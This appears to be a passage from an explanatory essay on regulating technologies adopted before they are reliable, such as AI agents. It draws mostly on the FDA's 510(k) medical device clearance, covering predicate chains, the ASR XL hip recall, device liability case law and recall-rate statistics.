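# Regulating AI products that the market adopts before they are reliable

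## Why buyers adopt unreliable products, and what regulators can do

Much safety regulation assumes that somebody can find out how safe a product is before many people depend on it. That assumption fails for some technologies because buyers adopt them while they still break down in ways nobody has measured. By the time the evidence comes in, hospitals, drivers or firms already rely on the product. Steamboat boilers spread this way in the nineteenth century, and some medical devices and driver-assistance systems in cars did later. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions with limited human supervision, are spreading this way now. Reliability here means how consistently, robustly and predictably a product performs, and how bad its failures are, so a product with a high average success rate can still be unreliable.

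### Why buyers do not wait

The simplest reason buyers adopt unreliable products is that the benefit starts on the first day, while the failures come later and irregularly. Often the prospect of a benefit is enough. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 700 corporate executives in the winter of 2025–26. Nearly 60% of the firms had invested in AI in 2025, and more than 80% expected to do so in 2026. The executives estimated that AI raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the gain computed from their firms' own revenue and employment figures was much smaller in every major industry. The researchers think that revenue lags behind real improvements, but executives may also overrate what they have bought. *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* (Ngo and Waddell, 2026) reports a similar pattern among more than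 250 firms in the Richmond Federal Reserve's region. Although 83% used AI in at least one business operation, most were still working out how to use it and when it would pay off.

Rivals add pressure. A firm that waits may lose customers to one that does not, so it compares adopting with falling behind. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, 46% of respondents worried that their company might be behind its competitors in adopting AI agents. Knowles (2026), in *Survey finds firms deploy AI agents before ready*, reports on 260 practitioners and engineering leaders at large organisations, 64% of whom said that their organisation had put agents into use before they felt ready. (Monte Carlo, which ran that survey, sells monitoring software, and PwC sells advice on adoption, so both have an interest in the answer.)

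*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case of rivalry, the race to build AI that matches human abilities generally. In a range of conditions it calls the "suicide region", competitors deploy as fast as they can even though each expects to lose by doing so. This happens only if the winner takes almost the whole prize and a catastrophe would harm everyone. A firm choosing office software has less reason to rush, because the second firm to adopt still gets most of the benefit.

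Another reason to adopt early is that some faults appear only when a product is used in real conditions. A buyer who waits learns nothing about them unless somebody else goes first. Sellers make the same argument for releasing their products. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who holds that the only way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

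Finally, much of the harm may fall on people who took no part in the purchase, and even a buyer who weighs its own gains and losses correctly will leave that harm out. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for the social media platform that carries it.

### A worked example

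Suppose a product has a probability of 0.7 of being good and 0.3 of being bad. If it is good, the buyer gains 10. If it is bad, the buyer gains nothing and the product does harm of 40, of which the buyer bears 30%, or 12. The buyer's expected gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and expected loss is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so the buyer adopts the product. Society's expected gain is also 7, but its expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so it would be better off without the product.

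If a regulator can spot a bad product and withdraw it after a quarter of the period, and harm accrues evenly, expected harm falls from 12 to 3 and selling early becomes worthwhile for society as well. This is the whole argument for allowing a product onto the market and monitoring it. The argument is good when its conditions hold, but the last two rows of the table show how easily they fail.

| Situation | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net |
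|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own reckoning | 7 | 3.6 | +3.4 |
| Society, with no withdrawal | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| Society, with withdrawal after a quarter of the period | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| The same, but harm continues at half its rate after withdrawal | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| The same, but the regulator spots only half of the bad products | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Harm can continue after a product is withdrawn, for example because a surgeon cannot easily remove an implant, or because an organisation has dismissed the staff who knew the old way of working. Harm can also go unnoticed because victims do not connect an injury with the product, or because nobody collects the reports. With the other values as in the third row, early sale is worthwhile only if the regulator catches more than five in nine bad products. Even if the regulator catches all of them and withdrawal ends all the harm, it must act before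 about 58% of the period has passed. The example also optimistically assumes that the regulator never withdraws a good product by mistake and that everyone knows the odds at the start.

Competition can lead a buyer to adopt a product it would otherwise decline. In the same example, suppose the buyer bears 60% of the harm. Its expected loss from harm is then 7.2, which is 0.2 more than the product's benefit to it, so it declines. But if declining would lose it customers worth 1 to a competitor, it adopts, because a net loss of 0.2 is better than a loss of 1.

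### The regulator's tools

Regulators have seven main ways to change these sums. Some act before the first sale and others after it.

- Premarket review is any check by a regulator that a product must pass before its maker may sell it. It can prevent harm altogether, but it holds up good products along with bad ones.
- Equivalence is a lighter kind of premarket review, in which the maker shows that the product is sufficiently like one already on sale. Most of the medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews reach the market like this, through 510(k) clearance.
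- Time-limited authorisation is permission to sell a product, or to receive payment for it, that ends unless the maker supplies stated evidence by a set date.
- Reporting rules oblige makers, and sometimes users, to notify the regulator of injuries and malfunctions. They feed postmarket surveillance, the collection and analysis of evidence about a product's failures after it is on sale. A count of failures becomes a rate only when the regulator also has exposure data, that is, figures on how much people use the product.
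- A recall is the correction or removal of a marketed product that is defective or breaks the law. For software it is often an update.
- Liability makes the party responsible for a harm pay the victims afterwards, usually through the courts.
- Insurance spreads that cost, and an insurer that charges more for riskier conduct gives its customers a reason to take care. Insurers may also decline the risk: Guerreiro and colleagues point to recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

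### Two errors

A regulator who has to decide before the evidence is complete can approve a bad product or delay a good one. The public is more likely to notice the first error, because people injured by an approved product can complain, sue and testify before a legislature. When patients die waiting for a treatment that would have saved them, they and their families seldom know it.

In the example above, society loses 0.7 in expected benefit for each tenth of a period spent waiting. A free and perfect premarket test that takes a quarter of the period leaves a net benefit of 5.25, which is more than the 4 from selling at once and withdrawing after a quarter. If the test takes more than three sevenths of the period, selling at once is better. A successful early sale therefore does not show that review would have been a mistake, because that depends on how long the review would have taken and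 what it would have caught.

The best-known estimate of lives lost to delay concerns drugs. Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, which began in 1992, drug makers pay fees to the FDA and the agency commits to deadlines for its decisions. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It put the harm from drugs approved under the Acts and later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 life-years, as an extreme upper bound. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, adds that the method uses only approval times, withdrawal times and sales, and rests on a number of assumptions.

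The upper bound is weak because reports sent to the FDA capture only some of the injuries that drugs cause. For one of the withdrawn drugs, the painkiller Vioxx, epidemiologists who compared patients' records estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra heart attacks in the United States, about 44% of them fatal. At some 16 years of life lost per death, Vioxx alone would account for more than 600,000 life-years. Nobody knows whether a slower review would have stopped it, so this loss can't simply be attributed to faster review. But it shows that one rare mistake about a widely used product can outweigh the gains from years of quicker decisions. Delay also leads to deaths, but this evidence doesn't establish that it leads to more of them than haste does.

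### The economics of approving now and learning later

Economists first treated the problem as a choice between liability enforced by courts and regulation by an agency. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two on four factors. The case for liability is stronger when the parties know more about the risk than the regulator does, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows. It is weaker when firms could not pay for all the harm they might do, or when victims might never sue. Administrative cost tends to favour liability, since courts have work to do only after harm has happened.

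In the example, the buyer declines the product only if it bears more than about 58% of the harm. If victims recover their losses in one case out of three, the buyer's share rises from 30% to about 53%, and it still adopts the product. A buyer whose whole wealth is below 23 also adopts it, whatever the courts do, because it cannot lose more than it has. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that using both liability and regulation is generally better, because neither achieves the right reduction of risk alone. Regulators lack information, and liability is weaker in the ways just described.

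*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds time to Shavell's static comparison. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society, and noisy evidence about which it is accumulates gradually. Before launch, somebody pays for tests. An ideal planner abandons the product if the probability that it is good falls below one threshold and launches it if that probability rises above another. After launch, evidence keeps arriving, perhaps at a different speed and at no direct cost, and the planner withdraws the product if the probability falls below a third threshold.

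An unregulated firm earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so it launches immediately and never withdraws. The best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. When that outside benefit is small, a firm that needs approval tests too much, because it keeps spending in the hope of getting a poor product through. The regulator should then set approval and withdrawal standards at the planner's thresholds and use liability to discourage the excess testing. When the outside benefit is large, firms may give up on valuable products too soon, so the regulator should drop liability and set more lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal.

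Henry and colleagues see this pattern in practice. Ordinary consumer products are regulated mainly through liability, while drugs, which have large health benefits, go through long trials and rarely face liability. Aircraft fall in between. American courts have been less consistent. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device shielded its maker from claims under state law, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it refused drug makers the same protection.

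The argument here relies heavily on two assumptions, that evidence arrives after launch without anyone paying for it and that withdrawal ends the harm. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) relax the second assumption in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*. They study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become known only once they are under way, and find that under some conditions a regulator does better by committing in advance not to reopen its decision.

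Acemoglu and Lensman put irreversibility at the centre. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and a sector that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. A planner adopts it in a given sector when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is the immediate gain, which is the new technology's quality Q_N, scaled by its usefulness α in the sector, minus the old technology's quality Q_O. The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the current probability μ that a disaster is coming, the rate λ at which it arrives if so, the chance η that the sector cannot go back, and the value the sector would then lose. That value includes the old output forgone, which grows at the rate g_O, and the damage δ in excess of the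 new output, which grows at the rate g_N, both discounted at the rate ρ. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls, and adoption spreads from the least dangerous sectors to the others.

In one illustration, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its capabilities and because a short delay matters little when future output will be so high. When damage is small relative to output, however, faster growth should speed up adoption. Firms follow the same rule but count only the damage they bear themselves, so they adopt too early.

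A tax on use equal to the expected damage that the firm ignores would correct this, but its size is very sensitive to the assumptions. In a sector where the damage is three times output and the firm bears a little over half of it, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives an initial tax of about 45% of the new technology's output at 2.6% growth, and more than 300% at 3.8%. The tax rises this sharply because the formula divides by the gap between the discount rate, here 4%, and growth. Nobody could set a real tax from such numbers. The more usable result is that a government can improve on free adoption by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

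All this depends on society learning about the danger just by waiting, however few sectors adopt AI. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that if people learn about harms through use, there is generally a case for faster adoption because it reveals the harms sooner, and that this case is stronger when adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation and the disruption of education among the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

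In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that knowledge comes both from scaling a technology up and from the passage of time, and that nobody can scale it back down. They prove that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. This result holds whatever the firm privately learns, and for any firm that discounts the harms or overvalues the gains in the way the model allows. Among policies that protect equally well against the worst case, the cap is the only one that the regulator would still want to carry out later. Guerreiro and colleagues instead arrive at a two-step rule. The regulator either allows release or requires a test on a limited group of users, and after a test it decides between general release and withdrawal. Taxes fail in their model because developers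 are more optimistic than society and the regulator cannot observe by how much.

A limited release can miss rare failures because the test group is small. A failure that affects one user in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among 1,000 testers. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a test may need to include the whole population before it is certain to produce information, which amounts to a full release.

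Regulation can also discourage firms from looking for harm before launch. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that can investigate its product before launch only by taking resources away from development, and a regulator that can investigate only after launch. They find that the fines and bans that lead the regulator to act efficiently also remove the firm's reason to investigate. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator would have allowed the product anyway, so disclosing the harm only earns the firm a fine. If the expected harm is large, proof of its exact size may avert a ban, but the fine then takes the whole profit. To give firms a reason to investigate, the regulator therefore has to accept some inefficiency elsewhere, for example by capping fines. When firms compete for a market, each one investigates less, although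 together they may find out more. The model concerns products that the maker cannot easily modify, such as asbestos. A software firm that can fix the problems it finds has more reason to investigate.

Coronary stents (small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery) offer an unusually good test of whether buyers learn about a product by using it. European rules required evidence of safety, while the FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, often from large trials. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the two markets from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. If doctors learned from experience, their choices should have settled down as they used each new stent. That happened for stents that were going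 through American trials at the time, but for the others Grennan and Town found practically no learning from use, either within hospitals or across the market.

They do not find this surprising, because nobody was systematically linking the stents doctors implanted to patients' outcomes. They estimate that Europe would have gained from trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than its rules required, while American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best available. The comparison covers only evidence of effectiveness, since both markets had safety rules. They also estimate that welfare would rise by 15 to 18% if surveillance after sale produced as much information as a trial at no extra cost, a larger gain than from any change to the length of the trials. Gans's argument for speed needs something close to that surveillance, which Europe had not built in ten years of early stent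 sales.

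## How 510(k) clearance works and where it weakens

The American stents in that comparison went through clinical trials because the FDA treats stents as high-risk devices. Most devices it reviews need only 510(k) clearance, a lighter check in which the FDA compares the new device with one already on sale, called the predicate.

### A stopgap that became the main route

Before 1976 the FDA generally did not review medical devices before sale. The Medical Device Amendments of that year sorted devices into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of Class I, powered wheelchairs of Class II and implantable pacemakers of Class III. Congress intended Class III devices to need premarket approval (PMA), a review of evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.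 Makers of other devices had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling them, under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

Congress let the many devices already in use stay on the market. A new device could be sold on the same terms if it was substantially equivalent to one of them, so it did not have to go through a review that its older competitor had never faced. A device with no equivalent automatically went into Class III. According to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, Congress intended 510(k) as a "short-term expedient" to help the FDA classify all the devices on sale.

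The FDA was supposed to control Class II devices in the long term by writing performance standards for each type. It never wrote them for the vast majority of types, so equivalence remained the test. In 1990 Congress allowed makers to cite predicates that had entered the market through clearance after 1976, so a chain of comparisons could grow to any length. In 1997 it exempted most Class I types and some Class II types from 510(k). It also narrowed the issues the FDA could consider and told the agency to ask for only the "least burdensome" evidence about new technology.

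Some high-risk devices also used the lighter route. Congress had temporarily let Class III types from before 1976 stay on it, and in 1990 told the FDA to schedule their move to PMA. The agency had still not finished in December 2012, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), an article by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

### A submission, step by step

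For example, a manufacturer of powered wheelchairs might want to replace a lead-acid battery with a lithium one. The steps below follow the decision flowchart in *The 510(k) Program*, the FDA's 2014 guidance for manufacturers and FDA reviewers.

1. The maker chooses a predicate, here probably its current wheelchair. Any device will do if it was lawfully on sale before 28 May 1976, if the FDA has moved it down from Class III, or if it has already been through clearance. A maker that combines features of several devices may cite more than one.
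2. The FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use. If they do not, the new device is not substantially equivalent.
3. The reviewer compares their technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source. If these are the same, the new device is equivalent. A lithium battery is a different energy source, so this review continues.
4. The reviewer asks whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new hazard of an unfamiliar kind would end the review here. If the FDA regards overheating as a hazard it already considers in wheelchairs, the submission goes on.
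5. The reviewer judges whether the maker's test methods are acceptable, and then whether the results show that the new wheelchair is as safe and effective as the old one. The tests are often bench tests, done in a laboratory without patients, but the FDA can ask for clinical data.
6. The FDA issues its decision. If the device is equivalent, the maker may sell it. Otherwise the maker has to submit better evidence or use another route.

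The reviewer never has to establish that the old wheelchair is safe. In 1976 nobody had established this for individual devices either, because the expert panels that sorted them judged only types of device. The Institute of Medicine concludes that many cleared devices are therefore equivalent to products that no one ever individually evaluated. Its committee also found that nearly all submissions for devices with new technological characteristics end in a finding of equivalence.

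The choice of predicate can affect how long clearance takes. *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of 239 venture-backed firms with clearances between 2001 and 2019. Firms that compared their first product with a focused set of established devices tended to be cleared sooner. For second products, clearance tended to be faster when firms cited their own earlier device. The study covers only successful applications, so it can't show which choices lead to refusal. But it suggests that a firm seeking quick clearance has a reason to extend its own chain of predicates.

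### Approval and the De Novo route

Since 1997, makers of new types of device with low or moderate risk have been able to request De Novo classification instead of a PMA when no suitable predicate exists. The FDA then examines whether the available controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. If it finds that they do, later devices can cite the device as a predicate. Their chain then begins with a product that the FDA assessed for safety and effectiveness, which is not true of most chains.

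| | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | Equivalence to a predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical evidence |
| Devices a year | 2,825 on average, 2008–2017 | A few dozen in recent years | 31 on average, 2008–2017 |
| Standard FDA fee, fiscal 2026 | $26,067 | $173,782 | $579,272 |
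| Time for a decision | Goal of 112 calendar days in total by 2027 | Goal of 150 days of FDA time | 180 days of FDA time by law, often longer in total |
| Can later devices cite it as a predicate? | Yes | Yes | No |

The annual counts for 510(k) and PMA come from Dubin and colleagues. MedTech Dive reported the 112-day goal, which the FDA accepted in return for user fees. The goal was 128 days in 2023. Fees account for little of the difference in cost, since a clinical trial can cost many times more than the fee for reviewing it. A PMA also takes the FDA longer to review. When the Supreme Court compared the routes in 1996, it cited 1,200 hours of review for a PMA and an average of 20 for a 510(k).

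*Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) reports that 98% of the devices that need premarket review go through 510(k). The Institute of Medicine estimated that 67% of devices entering the market are exempt from this review, about a third are cleared, and 1% are approved.

PMA is a stronger check, but an uneven one. Dubin and colleagues cite research on cardiovascular devices in which only 27% of the studies behind approvals were randomised and 14% were blinded in any way. The cardiologist Rita Redberg warned in a 2013 interview published by her university, UCSF, that a PMA does not always involve a randomised trial. Makers can also change a device after approval through a supplement to the original PMA, often with weak clinical data or none. Studies have found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device. One such change led to the recall of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a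 wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. So under either system, a product can become very different from the version the FDA examined.

### Drift along a chain of predicates

Clearance requires each device to be as safe and effective as its predicate, but no test is precise enough to guarantee this, so small declines can accumulate over generations of devices. Suppose each generation has a failure rate 5% higher than the one before, a difference too small for anyone to notice. After ten generations, the rate is about 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If the first device failed in 4% of patients, the last fails in about 6.5%.

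With the usual statistical settings (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a trial would need about 154,000 patients in each group to tell a failure rate of 4% from one of 4.2%, but only about 1,230 to tell 4% from 6.5%. The accumulated decline is therefore quite easy to detect by comparing the newest device with the first. The 510(k) process does not require that comparison, and the first device may have left the market decades earlier.

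The 5% is only an illustration, and many cleared devices are surely better than their predicates. If five generations raised the failure rate by 5% and five lowered it by 5%, the last device would fail about 1% less often than the first. But the maker proposes the predicate and doesn't have to match the best device on sale, so the standard for clearance can stay low while good products improve.

Errors can also arise when a new device combines features from different predicates, such as the shape of one and the material of another. Critics call this a split predicate. The two features may interact badly, and the combination has no track record even though each feature does.

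A chain of predicates can also remain usable after earlier devices in it have failed. The law rules out a predicate only if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. If the maker withdraws a bad device voluntarily, as usually happens, the device can still serve as a predicate.

### The metal-on-metal hips

An artificial hip has a ball that turns in a cup. Most cups have a plastic lining, but in a metal-on-metal hip both surfaces are metal. One such implant was the ASR XL, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, their predicates and so on, and found 95 different devices.

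The FDA cleared the ASR XL hip implant in 2008 without a clinical trial, according to RAPS. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size resembled those of earlier devices, although its ball was larger. No earlier device had combined all three features. The chain of comparisons went back to the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, three hips from before 1976. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients who had them needed repeat operations much more often than patients with other hips. The three hips could still support the clearance because neither the FDA nor a court had removed them from the market.

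The ASR XL also did badly. Its surfaces could shed metal particles into the surrounding tissue, and many patients needed a second operation to replace the implant. Australia's national joint registry, which records hip operations and their outcomes, showed an excess of repeat operations after nine months, and the excess grew sharply with time. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, when surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. The company cited British registry data in which about 13% of patients with an ASR XL had needed a repeat operation within five years. In 2013 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle the claims of some 8,000 American patients.

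The FDA asked for clinical evidence only after the recall. On 6 May 2011 it ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products were performing in patients (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). In 2016 it required a PMA for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, 40 years after Congress created that route for high-risk devices.

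Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before sale. This is plausible. If ordinary hips fail in about 4% of patients within five years, a trial would need roughly 150 patients in each group to distinguish that rate from 13%. A trial of that size is feasible, but the full difference would have appeared only after five years. The registry revealed the problem much sooner because it covered a whole country's operations. The United States had no trial before sale and, without a comparable national registry at the time, no reliable way to spot the failures afterwards.

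### The advice to replace 510(k), and what followed

The FDA had itself asked the Institute of Medicine to review the 510(k) process. The institute's committee reported in July 2011 that the process generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and can't do so as long as the standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. It advised the FDA to stop investing in the process and to collect the information needed to design a new system that would oversee Class II devices before and after sale. Under the committee's proposal, Congress would then write that system into law.

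The committee did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and it thought that long use gave some confidence in older products. But it also found the data on marketed devices too poor to show how much harm those devices did, which weakens this reassurance. The committee could not tell whether 510(k) had helped or hindered innovation.

FDAnews' *IOM* (2011) reported that both the FDA and the industry rejected the main recommendation. The agency said it was open to improvements but that the process should not be abolished. AdvaMed, the industry's main trade association, objected that the committee wanted to replace a working system with one it had not specified. The committee had admitted that nobody yet had the information to design a replacement. Shapiro later defended equivalence as the right test for most devices. That is easiest to accept for a simple product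 whose faults show quickly and whose predicates have long, good records, and much harder to accept for an implant that takes five years to fail.

Later reforms have not changed the basic standard. The FDA had published 55 proposals for changing the program and its use of science in August 2010, and Medtech Insight's *510(k) Report* notes that the only one the agency rejected outright was to stop accepting split predicates. A more promising change, adopted in 2019, began with a draft that Citeline described in *Proposed FDA Guidance Would Provide Alternate Route For 510(k) Applications*. Makers of some well-understood types of device can now meet performance criteria set by the FDA instead of testing their products directly against a predicate. Where the FDA has written these criteria, they remove the main cause of drift because they stay the same from one generation of devices to the next.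 In effect, this revives for a few types of device the performance standards that Congress expected in 1976.

The FDA also considered publishing the names of devices cleared on the basis of old predicates, starting with those more than ten years old. It explained why it dropped the idea in *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance document. An old implant may have decades of reassuring data behind it, while old software may lack modern security features, so age is a poor guide to quality. The draft instead recommends that makers choose a predicate that

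- reached the market through well-established test methods;
- meets or exceeds the safety and performance expected of it;
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use;
- has had no recall related to its design.

Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, reports on research into 156 cleared devices that had undergone a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind. About 44% of them had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Eric Henry, an adviser to device makers, told Schmitt that a maker may have corrected the fault long before anybody cites the device as a predicate. That is fair, but a reviewer would still want to know whether the new product has inherited the fault.

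The draft would not necessarily have stopped the ASR XL, because its advice concerns the predicate that a maker cites, and the three discontinued hips lay further back in the chain. Even a final version would only make recommendations. In March 2026 the FDA still marked the draft as not for implementation. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it under "Under Construction", along with companion drafts on clinical data and implants. *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development* explains that this heading covers documents that the FDA means to develop when resources permit but has left off its two priority lists. The FDA aims to resolve 80% of drafts within three years of the end of public comment, a period that ends in December 2026 for this draft. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 are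 guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

### Lawsuits over cleared and approved devices

When premarket review is light, lawsuits can give makers another reason to take care. American patients mostly sue under state law, but the 1976 Amendments forbid states from imposing device requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Makers argued that this clause blocked injury claims, and the Supreme Court ruled differently for the two main routes to market.

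In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Lora Lohr to sue over a cleared device, a pacemaker wire whose failure had led to her emergency surgery. The FDA had compared the wire with older products but had not required any particular design, so a jury that found the design defective would not be contradicting a federal requirement. Most state-law claims over cleared devices have remained possible since then.

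In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with a PMA had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. Medtronic could not change the design without the FDA's permission, and the court ruled eight to one that a state verdict demanding a safer design would add to the federal requirements. The decision shielded Medtronic, but patients can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke the FDA's rules, for example by departing from the approved design.

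Liability gives a maker more reason to improve a device when more victims recover their losses. Suppose that a company sells 10,000 implants, that 1% of them fail, and that each failure does $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A better design would cost $2 million and halve the failures, preventing $5 million of harm, so it is worth having. If a third of the victims of a cleared device recover their losses, the better design saves the maker only about $1.7 million in damages, so the maker keeps the old one. If half of them recover, it saves $2.5 million and the maker improves the design. A maker protected by *Riegel* saves nothing in damages by improving the design. It may still act to protect its reputation or avoid a recall, but otherwise patients depend on the FDA to find problems before or after approval.

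This protection probably does little to draw makers towards the stricter route, because the device's class and whether a predicate exists largely determine which route applies. Clearance also saves money immediately, whereas lawsuits come years later, if at all.

Makers of cleared devices have also tried to use clearance as evidence that they acted responsibly. The Institute of Medicine's report made this harder, and Parker and Andrews's *IOM Recommends Elimination of 510(k) Process* examined what the report would mean for the lawyers who defend such companies. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep evidence of clearance from the jury in a case about C. R. Bard's surgical mesh, because clearance was such weak evidence of whether the mesh was safe.

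Replacing clearance with approval would therefore make it harder for patients to sue manufacturers, unless Congress also changed the law on such suits. People who received ASR hips could sue because the FDA had only cleared the implant. If the FDA had required a PMA and granted it based on a short trial, *Riegel* would probably have barred most of their claims.

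## What recall rates show about clearance and approval

If clearance is a weaker check than approval, cleared devices should go wrong more often than comparable approved ones. Nobody can follow tens of thousands of products closely enough to test this directly, so researchers count recalls instead. Their results seem contradictory at first, because most recalled devices were cleared, but an approved device is more likely to be recalled.

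### How a recall works

The FDA notes in *What is a Medical Device Recall?* that users don't always have to stop using a recalled device or return it, because the maker may correct it where it is. A correction may be a repair, a new label or extra monitoring of patients, according to the agency's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. Doctors therefore go on using many recalled devices that could injure patients, such as Abbott's MitraClip heart implant, an example from KFF Health News' *Unpacking the FDA's Non-Recall Recalls*.

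The maker nearly always starts a medical device recall. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 3,934 recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Makers found the problem in 96% of these cases. The FDA pointed out the problem in another 145, formally asked for one recall and ordered none. It has had the power to order recalls since 1990 and has used that power four times, most recently in 1992.

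A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days. It also writes a recall strategy, which sets out whom it will notify, how, and whether the public needs a warning. The FDA can recommend changes to this strategy but can impose them only through the slow procedure for ordering a recall. The agency decides how serious the recall is, taking into account any injuries so far and the danger to the people exposed. Class I recalls are the most serious, even though Class I devices are the lowest-risk kind.

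| Recall class | Risk to health | GAO's example | Share of recalls, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Serious harm or death is reasonably probable | Heart pump catheters that pierced the heart wall | 9% |
| II | Harm is temporary or reversible, or serious harm is a remote possibility | Artificial joint parts in faulty bags, which could make them wear out sooner | 88% |
| III | Harm is unlikely | Breathing circuits with the wrong expiry date on the package | 3% |

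In 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 business days to classify a Class I recall, down from 45 in 2020. Since November 2024 it has been testing early alerts, which warn the public before classification. In one case the alert came three business days after the recall began.

Finishing a recall takes much longer. The maker declares the recall complete once it has recovered or corrected every device it reasonably can, and the FDA then checks the work and terminates the recall. The Class I recalls that the FDA had terminated took an average of 632 business days, or about two and a half years. About 62% of the recalls GAO examined were still ongoing.

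Part of this delay is only paperwork. The FDA aims to terminate a recall within three months of its completion, but it missed this target for 74% of the recalls it terminated, so an open recall may concern a fault that the maker fixed long ago. However, FDA officials told GAO that they lack staff and so often skip the in-person checks on whether hospitals received and followed the recall notice. The agency had begun hiring three more people for recalls when a federal hiring freeze stopped it in early 2025.

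### Where the recalled devices come from

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most dangerous. Cleared devices accounted for 80 of them (71%), approved devices for 21 (19%) and devices exempt from review for 8 (7%). The researchers concluded that the system needed reform. In a later study reported by Healio (2024), 71.3% of the cardiovascular devices with Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022 were cleared devices.

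The obvious objection is that the FDA clears far more devices than it approves. Ralph Hall, a law professor, made it to a Senate committee in April 2011. In his written statement for the hearing, *A Delicate Balance* (2011), he counted 89 Class I recalls of cleared devices over five years, or 0.45% of the submissions in a typical five-year period. FDAnews' *Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison* (2011) reports a similar rate of 0.48%, from 80 recalls among 16,522 cleared devices. (Hall also advised a coalition with an interest in 510(k), but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.)

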